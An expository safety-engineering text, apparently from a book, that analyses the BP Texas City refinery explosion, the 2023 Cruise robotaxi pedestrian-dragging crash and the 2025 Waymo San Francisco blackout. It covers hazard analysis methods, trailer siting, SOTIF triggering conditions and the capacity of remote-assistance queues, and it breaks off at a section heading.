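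This can reveal problems that a failure modes analysis might miss, because nothing has to break. A valve that someone shuts on purpose is a perfectly good cause of "no flow". But the team still has to decide how far to follow the consequences. This is one line for the tower, worked in two ways:

| | Stopping at the safety valves | Following the liquid |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | More level | More level |
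| Cause | Outlet shut while filling continues | Outlet shut while filling continues |
| Consequence | Pressure rises; the valves open and the tower survives | The drum overflows and vapour reaches vehicles and trailers |
| Safeguards | Level alarms, safety valves | Level alarms, drum alarm |
| Action | None | Cut off the feed automatically at high level; fit a large enough drum and a flare; clear the area for start-ups |

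In the first version, the boundary stops just before the danger to people begins, because the team assumed that whatever leaves the safety valves goes somewhere safe. This wasn't careless, because the team was analyzing the tower, and the danger to a tower is that it bursts, which the valves prevented.

In a later line, the team would examine the drum, and "more flow" should prompt it to ask whether the drum could overflow. The team can answer only if it knows how much liquid might arrive. The valves passed about 8,500 gallons a minute, enough to fill the drum and stack in under three minutes if nothing drained away. None of the three HAZOPs identified an overflow from the tower to the drum and stack, and none checked the drum's size. The teams listed a pump and the drum's alarm as safeguards. The industry's main guide to relief systems wouldn't have helped them much, because overfilling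 was not among the 16 causes of excess pressure it listed.

A separate review of the relief system did consider overfilling, but judged it not credible because the tower had a level instrument and an alarm. BP had not put either on its list of critical instruments, and the CSB found no record of any work on the level instrument in the previous five years. The analysts relied on a safeguard that nobody had properly checked, as happened with the thermostatic switches on Apollo 13.

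An earlier incident was also evidence that overfilling was a realistic possibility. In February 1994, another tower in the same unit filled with liquid and sent a large vapour cloud out of the same stack. The 1998 HAZOP team did not address this incident.

The guide words lead to the right question, "more level", and a team with a record of past incidents and a sketch of the surroundings could have answered it. A sensible rule would be to follow any escaping material until something contains it, burns it safely or dilutes it below the point where it can ignite.

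### Mapping where gas may occur

Hazardous-area classification deals with the ignition source. Engineers map where flammable gas may occur, and there they allow only equipment that will not ignite it. International practice uses three zones for gas. In Zone 0, a flammable mixture is present continuously or for long periods. In Zone 1, it is likely to occur occasionally in normal operation. In Zone 2, it is unlikely in normal operation and would last only a short time. American refineries have traditionally used two "divisions" based on similar principles.

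These zones usually extend tens of feet from a likely leak, such as a vent or a pump seal. A truck 25 feet from the drum might well have been inside one, and site rules can keep vehicles out. But the cloud at Texas City was hundreds of feet across. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for classifying gas areas excludes catastrophic failures, which is reasonable because a zone big enough for this cloud would have included a road, several buildings and a furnace that needs a flame to work.

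Area classification therefore makes it less likely that an ordinary leak will ignite. It gives little assurance about a large one.

### Will something ignite the cloud?

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who advised the company ICI on safety, told designers to assume that a large vapour cloud will ignite. He thought an ignition source always turns up on an industrial site, however carefully engineers remove the ones they know about, so they should prevent fuel and air from mixing. Before the Apollo 1 fire, NASA had relied on the assumption that it could keep ignition sources out.

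*Classification of Hazardous Locations* (Cox, Lees and Ang, 1990) estimates that about 1 percent of leaks smaller than one kilogram per second ignite. For leaks above 50 kilograms per second, it estimates 8 percent for liquids and 30 percent for gases. The CSB's figures imply that the stack released about 175 kilograms per second before the explosion, which puts it in the largest class. On these averages, the cloud was more likely to disperse than to ignite.

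The stack's history seems to support the lower figures. The CSB found six releases between 1994 and 2004 that formed vapour clouds at or near ground level, and none exploded. If each cloud had an 8 percent chance of igniting, the chance that none of the six would ignite was 61 percent. If each had a 30 percent chance, it was 12 percent.

But the same figures give a 44 percent chance that at least one of seven releases ignites, or 92 percent at the higher rate. This calculation treats the releases as independent and equally large, which overstates the size of the earlier ones. A probability for one leak is useful for comparing risks, much as the FAA combined ignition with flammability for fuel tanks. But a designer has to consider every release over the plant's life, and for that Kletz's assumption is close enough to the truth. The averages also come from many kinds of site, and few leaks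 occur beside a road full of vehicles.

The six releases could have served as warnings, but Amoco and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents. Because the releases did no harm, they probably made the stack look safer than it was.

### How BP reviewed the trailers

If a cloud may ignite, the company still needs to know who is nearby. A siting study of occupied buildings estimates what explosions a unit could produce, how much blast pressure would reach each building and what the blast would do to the people inside. The company can then move a building, strengthen it or accept the risk.

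BP used a workbook inherited from Amoco. BP put the larger trailer in place at the start of September 2004, and a team reviewed it about a month later. The team brainstormed "what if" questions, then filled in a checklist that asked whether the trailer would be within 350 feet of a process unit. They correctly answered yes, which required a full siting analysis, but nobody on the team had been trained to do one. They attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and measured the trailer's distance from a warehouse.

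Contractors moved in that November without the unit superintendent's approval and with two items from the review still open. Early in 2005, BP placed nine more trailers in the same area without a review. The workbook's instructions were to treat a cluster of trailers as one building, so adding the nine trailers should also have changed the result for the first one.

A trained team might still have approved some of the trailers. The workbook exempted buildings that people occupied for less than 200 person-hours a week, averaged over a year. Suppose 13 people each work 40 hours a week in a trailer for eight weeks. They spend 520 person-hours a week there, but the yearly average is only 80, so the trailer is exempt. Averaging makes sense for comparing long-term risks, but it hides the number of people whom one explosion could kill. It also assumes that danger is spread evenly over the year,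 when maintenance brings in both the extra people and the start-ups. (The larger trailer was due to stay for at least six months, so on the same working hours it would have exceeded the limit.)

The workbook also underestimated the danger of a blast to people in trailers. It allowed trailers to stand half as far from a unit as brick buildings because it assumed that a trailer would roll over without collapsing on its occupants. It predicted that about 10 percent of occupants would die at a blast pressure of roughly 2.5 pounds per square inch. The pressure at the two nearest trailers was 2.5 to 2.8 pounds per square inch, and more than half the people at the meeting died. The American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes many of the standards refineries use, assumed a 10 percent death rate at only 1 pound per square inch for a wooden building. The CSB found that this more cautious estimate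 also understated the danger.

In 2003, BP maintenance planners discussed by email whether trailers needed to be moved or made blast-resistant, after studies of major risks showed that explosions could reach them. The Texas City study listed the site's top 80 risks, but the list didn't include this unit or any blowdown drum. The CSB found no sign that anyone settled the question about trailers before the explosion.

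### Reviewing changes

BP reviewed the trailer under its management of change procedure. Before anyone alters equipment, operating procedures, staffing or occupied buildings, a team is supposed to look for new hazards, and a manager has to approve the change. These reviews are useful because a HAZOP is out of date as soon as the plant changes. BP's next siting study of the whole refinery was not due until 2007, so this procedure was the only check on trailers that arrived before then.

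A review of changes works only when someone recognises that a change is taking place. Amoco treated the new drum of 1997 as a like-for-like replacement, even though the stack had a different diameter. In 2003, inspectors found that most of the baffles inside the drum, which helped separate liquid from vapour, had collapsed. They judged it too dangerous to continue, closed the drum and recommended no repairs. The drum's cooling-water sprays had also stopped working. Nobody reviewed the effect of either fault, presumably because neither was a deliberate change.

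Sometimes the change that creates a hazard happens outside the system's boundary. In 1957 the refinery moved the original drum about 200 feet to a corner of the unit because it had been a fire hazard in certain winds. The drum was still there in 2002, when BP installed electricity and other services on the open ground near that corner for trailers, which brought people closer to the drum.

### What changed afterwards

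In October 2005 the CSB urged API to set minimum safe distances for trailers and to assess them separately from permanent buildings. In 2007 API published Recommended Practice 753, a standard for portable buildings. Under this standard, companies should keep people away from process areas where they can, and must not put light wooden trailers in the zone closest to a potential explosion. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion*, the CSB accepted API's response and closed the recommendation.

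There was less agreement about the stacks. BP promised to eliminate open blowdown systems for flammable material at its five American refineries. API added warnings to its guidance, but an API staff member told Oil & Gas Journal that the organization still considered well-designed and well-run blowdown drums reliable in certain circumstances.

It is hard to show that the trailer standard has saved lives, because such accidents are rare. The CSB cites one earlier case, a 1995 fire at a Pennsylvania refinery that killed five people, two of them contractors in trailers near the burning tanks. The two accidents were ten years apart, so even a long period without another would be weak evidence that the standard works.

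The damage at Texas City is better evidence of whether distance helps. *Trailer siting issues*, a paper on the accident, reports 44 damaged trailers and injuries in trailers as far as 479 feet from the release. The CSB found that wooden trailers between 240 and 620 feet away had significant wall damage and some structural failures, while those farther away mostly had broken windows and fallen objects. BP's new minimum distance of 500 feet would therefore have prevented most or all of the deaths, though probably not every injury. BP also moved many staff to a building outside the refinery, which protects them without the need to calculate blast pressure.

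Moving people away from a tower does not stop it from overfilling. In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, staff at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up because the outlet valve was shut and a newly installed level instrument had failed. This tower did have a flare system, but liquid filled its drum and got into the fuel supply, and flames came out of two furnaces. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of Texas City, also describes the accident as relevant to a later fatal release of naphtha, a petrol-like liquid, at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

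## Cruise in San Francisco: a collision begun by another car

A refinery can ban trucks from the area around a vent stack, but a driverless car has to share the street with everyone else on it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then drove another 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

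Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes, and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with large parts of Exponent's blacked out. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicles, merged the reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) and drew the safety lessons that both firms had left out of scope.

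### Two collisions and a pull-over

Shortly before 9:30 pm, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
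|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
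| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked when she landed in its lane, about half a second earlier than it did. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping would have taken another second or so.

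Exponent's summary also suggests that the robotaxi might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because the first collision came about two seconds before the last chance to brake. The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, not whether other road users might hit each other.

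Koopman also criticizes the robotaxi for speeding up by 8 mph earlier, while the woman was walking across its lane. It did so because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Slowing down would have left more time to respond to anything that happened next.

### Why the robotaxi drove on

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The dragging resulted from several parts of the design working together, along with an error in a map.

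After a collision, the software estimated which side of the car had taken the impact and how severe it was. It treated anything other than a vehicle as a person, which was suitably cautious. It located the impact using tracking data from the instant before. But the woman was lying so low and so close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidars (laser sensors that measure distance). They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

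A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after this side impact the software directed the robotaxi to pull over into the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane. However, its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and kept driving.

A wide-angle camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Her body held the car back so much that a wheel spun, and the software took the mismatch between the wheels for a malfunction and stopped the car. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car might otherwise have travelled up to 100 feet.

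The trigger was the Nissan driver's collision. The latent hazards were that the Cruise car located impacts unreliably, had a rule to pull over afterwards, and was poor at detecting a person underneath it. These hazards had been present on earlier trips, and another trigger could have exposed them. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the dangerous condition as a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, who could also be someone who had tripped.

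### A standard for hazards without faults

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Another standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

In the standard, a functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or in the system's technical ability. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that activates the weakness and makes the vehicle behave hazardously. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes on a motorway. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition of objects, and the triggering condition is the circumstances that caused the mistake.

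ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that the vehicle's behaviour causes. The reckless Nissan driver is therefore not a hazard under this standard. Leveson similarly treats a mountain as part of an aircraft's surroundings, not as a hazard. With this definition, the analyst focuses on what Cruise could change.

The crash involved at least four insufficiencies. Because of the redactions in Exponent's report, the second column is partly a judgement.

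| Insufficiency | Kind | What activated it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software did not consider collisions between other road users | Specification | The Nissan approached a stationary pedestrian | The robotaxi did not slow down |
| The lidars could not see low objects close to the car | Performance | She was on the ground in front of it | The software recorded a side impact |
| The rule allowed the car to move without checking underneath | Specification | The software recorded a side impact | The robotaxi pulled over |
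| The software could not recognise legs beside a wheel | Performance | She was partly under the car | The robotaxi kept moving |

The condition that activated the insufficiency came from another driver in the second row and from the robotaxi's own mistake in the third. An analyst who looked for triggering conditions only in the street would miss the one in the third row.

### What the car was designed for

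An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate. ISO says these conditions can concern place, time, surroundings or the system itself, such as its speed or how well its sensors perceive. Only a car at the highest level of automation has an unlimited domain.

As a small example of a domain, *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes straight inner-city roads with one lane in each direction, parking lanes alongside, pedestrians and stationary vehicles. An operator could also specify weather, darkness and a speed limit.

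The crash site would fit many descriptions of a self-driving car's domain, because it was a city street with traffic lights, a 25 mph limit and a pedestrian. It would still have fitted two seconds later, when the pedestrian was under the car. Designers who describe a domain only by its roads and weather have no reason to treat that moment differently. ISO's definition also includes the condition of the car, so designers could specify that a car that has just hit a person is outside its domain until somebody has checked the scene.

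The omission matters because later steps build on the domain. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) explains that developers define the domain, look for triggering conditions, and then turn those into scenarios and tests.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, calls known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and unknown hazardous ones Area 3. Here are the four areas with examples based on the crash:

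| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian is clear of the lane before the car arrives | Area 2: the car hits a pedestrian head-on and has to stay where it stops |
| Unknown | Area 4: a map error makes a car pull forward on an empty road | Area 3: a pedestrian lies in front of the car, and the software records a side impact |

The overall goal is to reduce the number of known and unknown hazardous scenarios, according to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024). Developers can test the known ones directly. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* says they have to show that the car is sufficiently unlikely to encounter the unknown ones.

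The crash appears to belong in Area 3, but that depends on what Cruise knew. In a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman notes that no public information shows whether Cruise had been tracking the risk and accepted it. If an engineer had already recorded the possibility, the scenario was in Area 2 and the crash was a management failure.

### Could Cruise have found the scenario?

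Cruise's staff thought the collision was too strange to anticipate. After the crash, some called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive described it as an extremely rare edge case. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would never have happened without the hit-and-run driver. Cruise called it a "singular incident" in its recall report.

Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable that one car could throw a pedestrian into another lane, and that developers' feelings about what is realistic should not override a methodical analysis. The Nissan's driver also had no part in the robotaxi's decision to pull over.

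Cruise was probably right that the event was rare. It estimated that its collision software could contribute to a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Before the accident, its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If such crashes occur at random, the chance of seeing at least one in *m* miles is

P = 1 − e^(−m/M)

where M is the average number of miles between them. For five million miles, P is 39 percent if M is 10 million and only 5 percent if M is 100 million. Driving around and waiting for the problem to appear would therefore probably have failed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists long-term fleet testing among the recommended ways to evaluate unknown scenarios, but it suits more common ones.

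A low rate per mile is also less reassuring when the fleet is large. The recall covered 950 units. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in 15 weeks and 100 million in about three years.

Cruise's investigation suggests a quicker method. After the crash, the company searched its driving records and ran extensive simulations of comparable situations, which took about three weeks. It could presumably have run similar simulations earlier if someone had thought to include a person on the ground. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to automate some of that thinking. AI agents generate layouts for a simulator, and the program flags a layout as an Area 3 scenario if it makes an autonomous system violate a safety limit. This can broaden a search considerably, but only within what the simulator represents, so a simulation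 that ends at the collision would never show the car dragging someone.

Another approach is to start from the harm. STPA, the method that the *STPA Handbook* teaches, looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, even when nothing has failed. ISO's draft has an annex on using it for automated vehicles. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies it to one concrete hazard, getting closer to a pedestrian than a suitable minimum distance. A person under the car is as close as possible, so this hazard remains after the car has stopped. For the command to pull over, an analysis could look like this:

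| How the command could be unsafe | Possible result after a collision |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it | The car blocks traffic or an ambulance, or another vehicle hits it |
| The software gives it when it shouldn't | The car drags a person |
| The software gives it too early | The car moves before a remote assistant can look |
| The command lasts too long | The car keeps pulling although something is holding it back |

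The analyst doesn't need to foresee the Nissan's part in the collision to write any row of the table. The second row describes the hazard whether the person was thrown, tripped or fell off a bicycle.

Cruise evidently had considered some of this, because its software was meant to keep the car stopped after a frontal collision with a person. If asked about the second row, its engineers might have answered that the collision detection system could distinguish a frontal collision from a side one. As with Apollo 13's thermostatic switches, somebody would then have had to test that answer in the conditions that mattered. A test with a dummy lying just in front of the bumper might have been enough. Whether Cruise ever did such a test isn't public.

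### After a collision

The minutes after a collision should have their own risk assessment, just as maintenance and storage should. Sensors may be damaged or blocked, tracking data may be wrong, and injured people may be where the car would normally drive.

Analysts can easily stop tracing an accident too early. *What's Really Different with AI?* analyzes a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and identifies the collision as the hazardous event. This makes sense for a study of how to avoid hitting someone, but it leaves out what the car does after the collision. At Texas City, the analysts similarly followed the liquid only as far as the safety valves.

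Cruise's pull-over was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", which ISO defines as a vehicle state that reduces risk when the car cannot complete its trip. Koopman points out that the name is misleading, since the risk need not be minimal. Leaving a traffic lane generally makes sense when a sensor is faulty, but it can be the worst choice when someone is under the car. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies STPA to emergency swerves, which are also meant to improve safety. It considers swerves that come too late or when there is no danger, which can cause a rear-end collision or loss of control.

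Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person is known, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it should wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds, but they had no chance to prevent the car from moving because it started again 0.05 seconds after it stopped.

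A robotaxi that waits in its lane can block traffic and emergency crews, and city officials had complained for months about stationary robotaxis doing this. Koopman suspects that these complaints influenced the pull-over rule, although the public version of Exponent's report doesn't confirm it. Still, a few seconds' delay seems justified when a person may be hurt, and the lane will probably close anyway. A rule to wait has a larger weakness, which is that it works only if a remote assistant is free to answer. Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its in-car safety drivers too soon, and that one could have prevented the dragging.

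The analysis has to cover the people as well as the car. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they had to use the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep the vehicle still.

### What happened to Cruise

By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise's staff tried to play the full video and waited for questions instead of explaining what had happened. Connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the video properly. Reporters got a version without the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

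California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, and on 2 November it recalled the software. The recall updated the collision detection system in a way that would have kept the robotaxi still on 2 October. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 percent of its employees. Koopman cites reports that the woman received $8 million to $12 million.

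Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead them. Critics thought this missed the larger problem. In *Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Incident Report* (2024), Koopman's first response was that remarkably little of the material concerned safety. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS (2024), objected to the talk of rebuilding trust, because a company can be trusted without being trustworthy. Both criticisms seem fair, since better communication would have helped Cruise keep its permits but would not have stopped the car from moving.

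Cruise resumed driving with human supervisors on 14 May 2024. That August, it recalled 1,194 units that had used earlier software (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2024). Cruise had offered to pay California's utilities regulator $75,000 and to report collisions and minimal risk conditions in more detail.

ISO had already added a clause to ISO 21448 in 2022 that called for developers to monitor their cars after launch and deal with newly discovered hazards. In 2025 and 2026, researchers were still building their methods around the standard's clauses on unknown scenarios and triggering conditions.

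NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, by which time Cruise had stopped operating and none of its automated driving software was in use on public roads. NHTSA had opened the case to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It counted five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and reported that the car had taken avoiding action each time. The recall that allowed NHTSA to close the case dealt only with what a car does after a collision, so the agency never settled whether the robotaxi should have been speeding up towards a woman in a crosswalk.

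## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: when many cars ask for help at once

Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman because it moved off before a remote assistant could look at the scene. Two years later, driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, blocked streets in the same city because they were waiting for remote staff. A power cut on 20 December 2025 had put out traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco, and the cars sent requests for human confirmation faster than Waymo's staff could answer them.

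### From the substation fire to the suspension

The power cut came from a fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E. About 130,000 customers lost electricity, Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo's side of the story is in a filing (Waymo (2026)) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi services. The city's side is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also submitted for the fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive. Together they give this timeline:

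| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 1:09 pm | PG&E's large outage begins; it peaks two hours later |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine |
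| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of stopped cars |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software also contacts remote assistance, a group of people who help from a distance when it can't determine how to proceed. The car then waits until one of them confirms that it can go or the software finds a way to proceed without their help.

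Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that fit the CPUC's definition of a car that "cannot proceed" without outside help. That averages about two stops per car, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreported the number of stops as more than 1,500 robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, 62 by the company's count, Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve the car.

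The filing mentions the outage at Waymo's own facilities only in a footnote and doesn't say what equipment it affected. That outage was a sign that the blackout was unusual, and it came nearly three hours before Waymo suspended the service. The blackout had also stopped cars in the streets and hit a depot, where a company would send its cars in an emergency.

### Ambulances, fire engines and a telephone on hold

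The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.

Three incidents held up the fire department. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car before other crews could get in. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm came upon a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. In Chinatown, a car fully blocked Grant Avenue while a fire engine was on its way to a burning building. The city had already sent two electronic messages telling robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

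Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters 31 times. They spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. A similar failure had occurred on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't give a full picture, because staff wrote them to run emergency services and the cars' effect is hard to separate from the blackout's. These problems make the total uncertain, but they hardly weaken the three fire department cases, which have times and street names. Staff also tend to leave things out when they are busy with an emergency. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city found at least four such incidents.

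The sources also differ on when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. One car outside a substation doesn't disprove that, but it shows that a fleet-wide average is a poor measure of harm, because a single car in the wrong place can delay a fire crew.

### A rule for a small fleet

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, that it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment". They had worked well in smaller outages. Requesting confirmation from a person is sensible when a car cannot determine whether a junction is safe, and requests from a handful of cars at a few dark junctions would cause no problems.

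All the cars in Waymo's fleet shared one support system, remote assistance. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars. Rather than watching particular cars, each assistant answers a request, usually within seconds, and returns to a common pool to wait for the next.

A pool like this saves a great deal of labour as long as the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout many need it at once. The substation fire triggered a latent hazard, which was the combination of a rule that made cars wait, a pool sized for ordinary demand, and a fleet large enough to overwhelm it. As with the two cable divisions at Browns Ferry, the arrangement was safe only if its parts had problems independently.

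This hazard could develop without anyone making a bad decision, because the rule stayed the same while the fleet grew. According to Fortune (2025), Waymo was on course for more than 14 million rides in 2025, over three times the previous year's total. At Texas City, BP's procedure for reviewing changes missed anything that staff did not recognise as a change, and adding one more car to a fleet is easy to overlook in the same way.

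Researchers had described this problem before the blackout. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models remote operators for robotaxis whose requests arrive up to 500 at a time. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) calculates that about 19,000 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. It adds that they could not cope if all the vehicles needed help at once.

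### Backlog or lost connection?

In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Other accounts attribute them to the mobile network, because a power cut can also disable phone masts. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* states that 5G service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), outside experts suspected the same.

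Waymo gave this theory some support at first. Two days after the blackout, a spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (*WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, 2025) that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. The blog post and the filing don't mention connectivity.

A complete loss of contact doesn't fit the evidence very well. Waymo says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds somewhere to pull over, so if the software worked as described, cars without any signal should have left the junctions. A weak signal is more plausible, and it would have made a backlog worse, because each request may take an assistant longer to handle when messages and video arrive slowly.

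Before Waymo explained the jams, Bryant Walker Smith suggested two further possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars may have rejected assistants' advice, which Waymo's software can do. Or the system for sorting and assigning requests may have worked badly under the load, which would cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone.

### When the queue starts to grow

Let λ be the number of requests per minute, *h* the mean time in minutes that an assistant spends on each, and *c* the number of assistants. On average, λ × *h* assistants are busy. The backlog grows whenever

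λ × *h* > *c*

and it grows by λ − *c*/*h* requests per minute.

The example below uses Waymo's February 2026 figure of 70 assistants. It assumes that the number was the same during the December blackout and that all 70 were free to answer questions about dark signals. The request rates and handling times are invented. The example also assumes that each request needs a person, although Waymo says its software settles most of them before anyone answers.

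| | Ordinary evening | Blackout | Blackout with slow connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Mean handling time | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Assistants needed | 33 | 83 | 125 |
| Requests that 70 assistants can answer per minute | 210 | 210 | 140 |
| Backlog after five minutes | None | 200 | 550 |
| Wait for a new request | Almost none | About 1 minute | About 4 minutes |

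On the ordinary evening, more than half the assistants are idle. In the blackout, demand exceeds capacity by only a fifth, but the queue grows every minute. Adding ten seconds to each request then makes the backlog grow almost three times as fast. So the two explanations are compatible, and a modest loss of network quality could have turned a tolerable delay into a long one.

In reality the queue would level off, because a car already waiting doesn't send another request. If requests in the third column fell back to 100 per minute, the 70 assistants would need about 14 minutes to clear the queue of 550 requests. San Francisco's recovery took much longer, perhaps because cars returning to a depot still had to cross dark junctions and get past each other.

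### What 7,000 crossings can't show

Waymo's main published measure of the evening is that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. This is decent evidence that the cars could usually manage a dark junction, but little evidence of whether the assistants were overloaded.

If the cars had made all 7,000 crossings between 1 and 6 pm and needed a person's confirmation for every one, they would have sent about 23 requests per minute. At 20 seconds each, those requests would have kept eight assistants busy. They would have had to take three minutes each to keep all 70 busy.

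There must therefore be another explanation. The requests may have come in a short burst, or each may have taken far longer than usual. Perhaps only a few of the 70 assistants were certified to answer them, since each type of request requires a separate certificate. Cars may also have sent several requests at one junction, or sent them at junctions they never managed to cross.

To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know the number of requests per minute, the handling times, how many qualified assistants were on duty, how many requests the software settled alone, and how often connections failed. Waymo declined to give Senator Markey its request rate or its ratio of assistants to cars, calling them trade secrets, and its filing did not include the other figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies he questioned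 refused to disclose how often people help their cars.

### Analysing a system of systems

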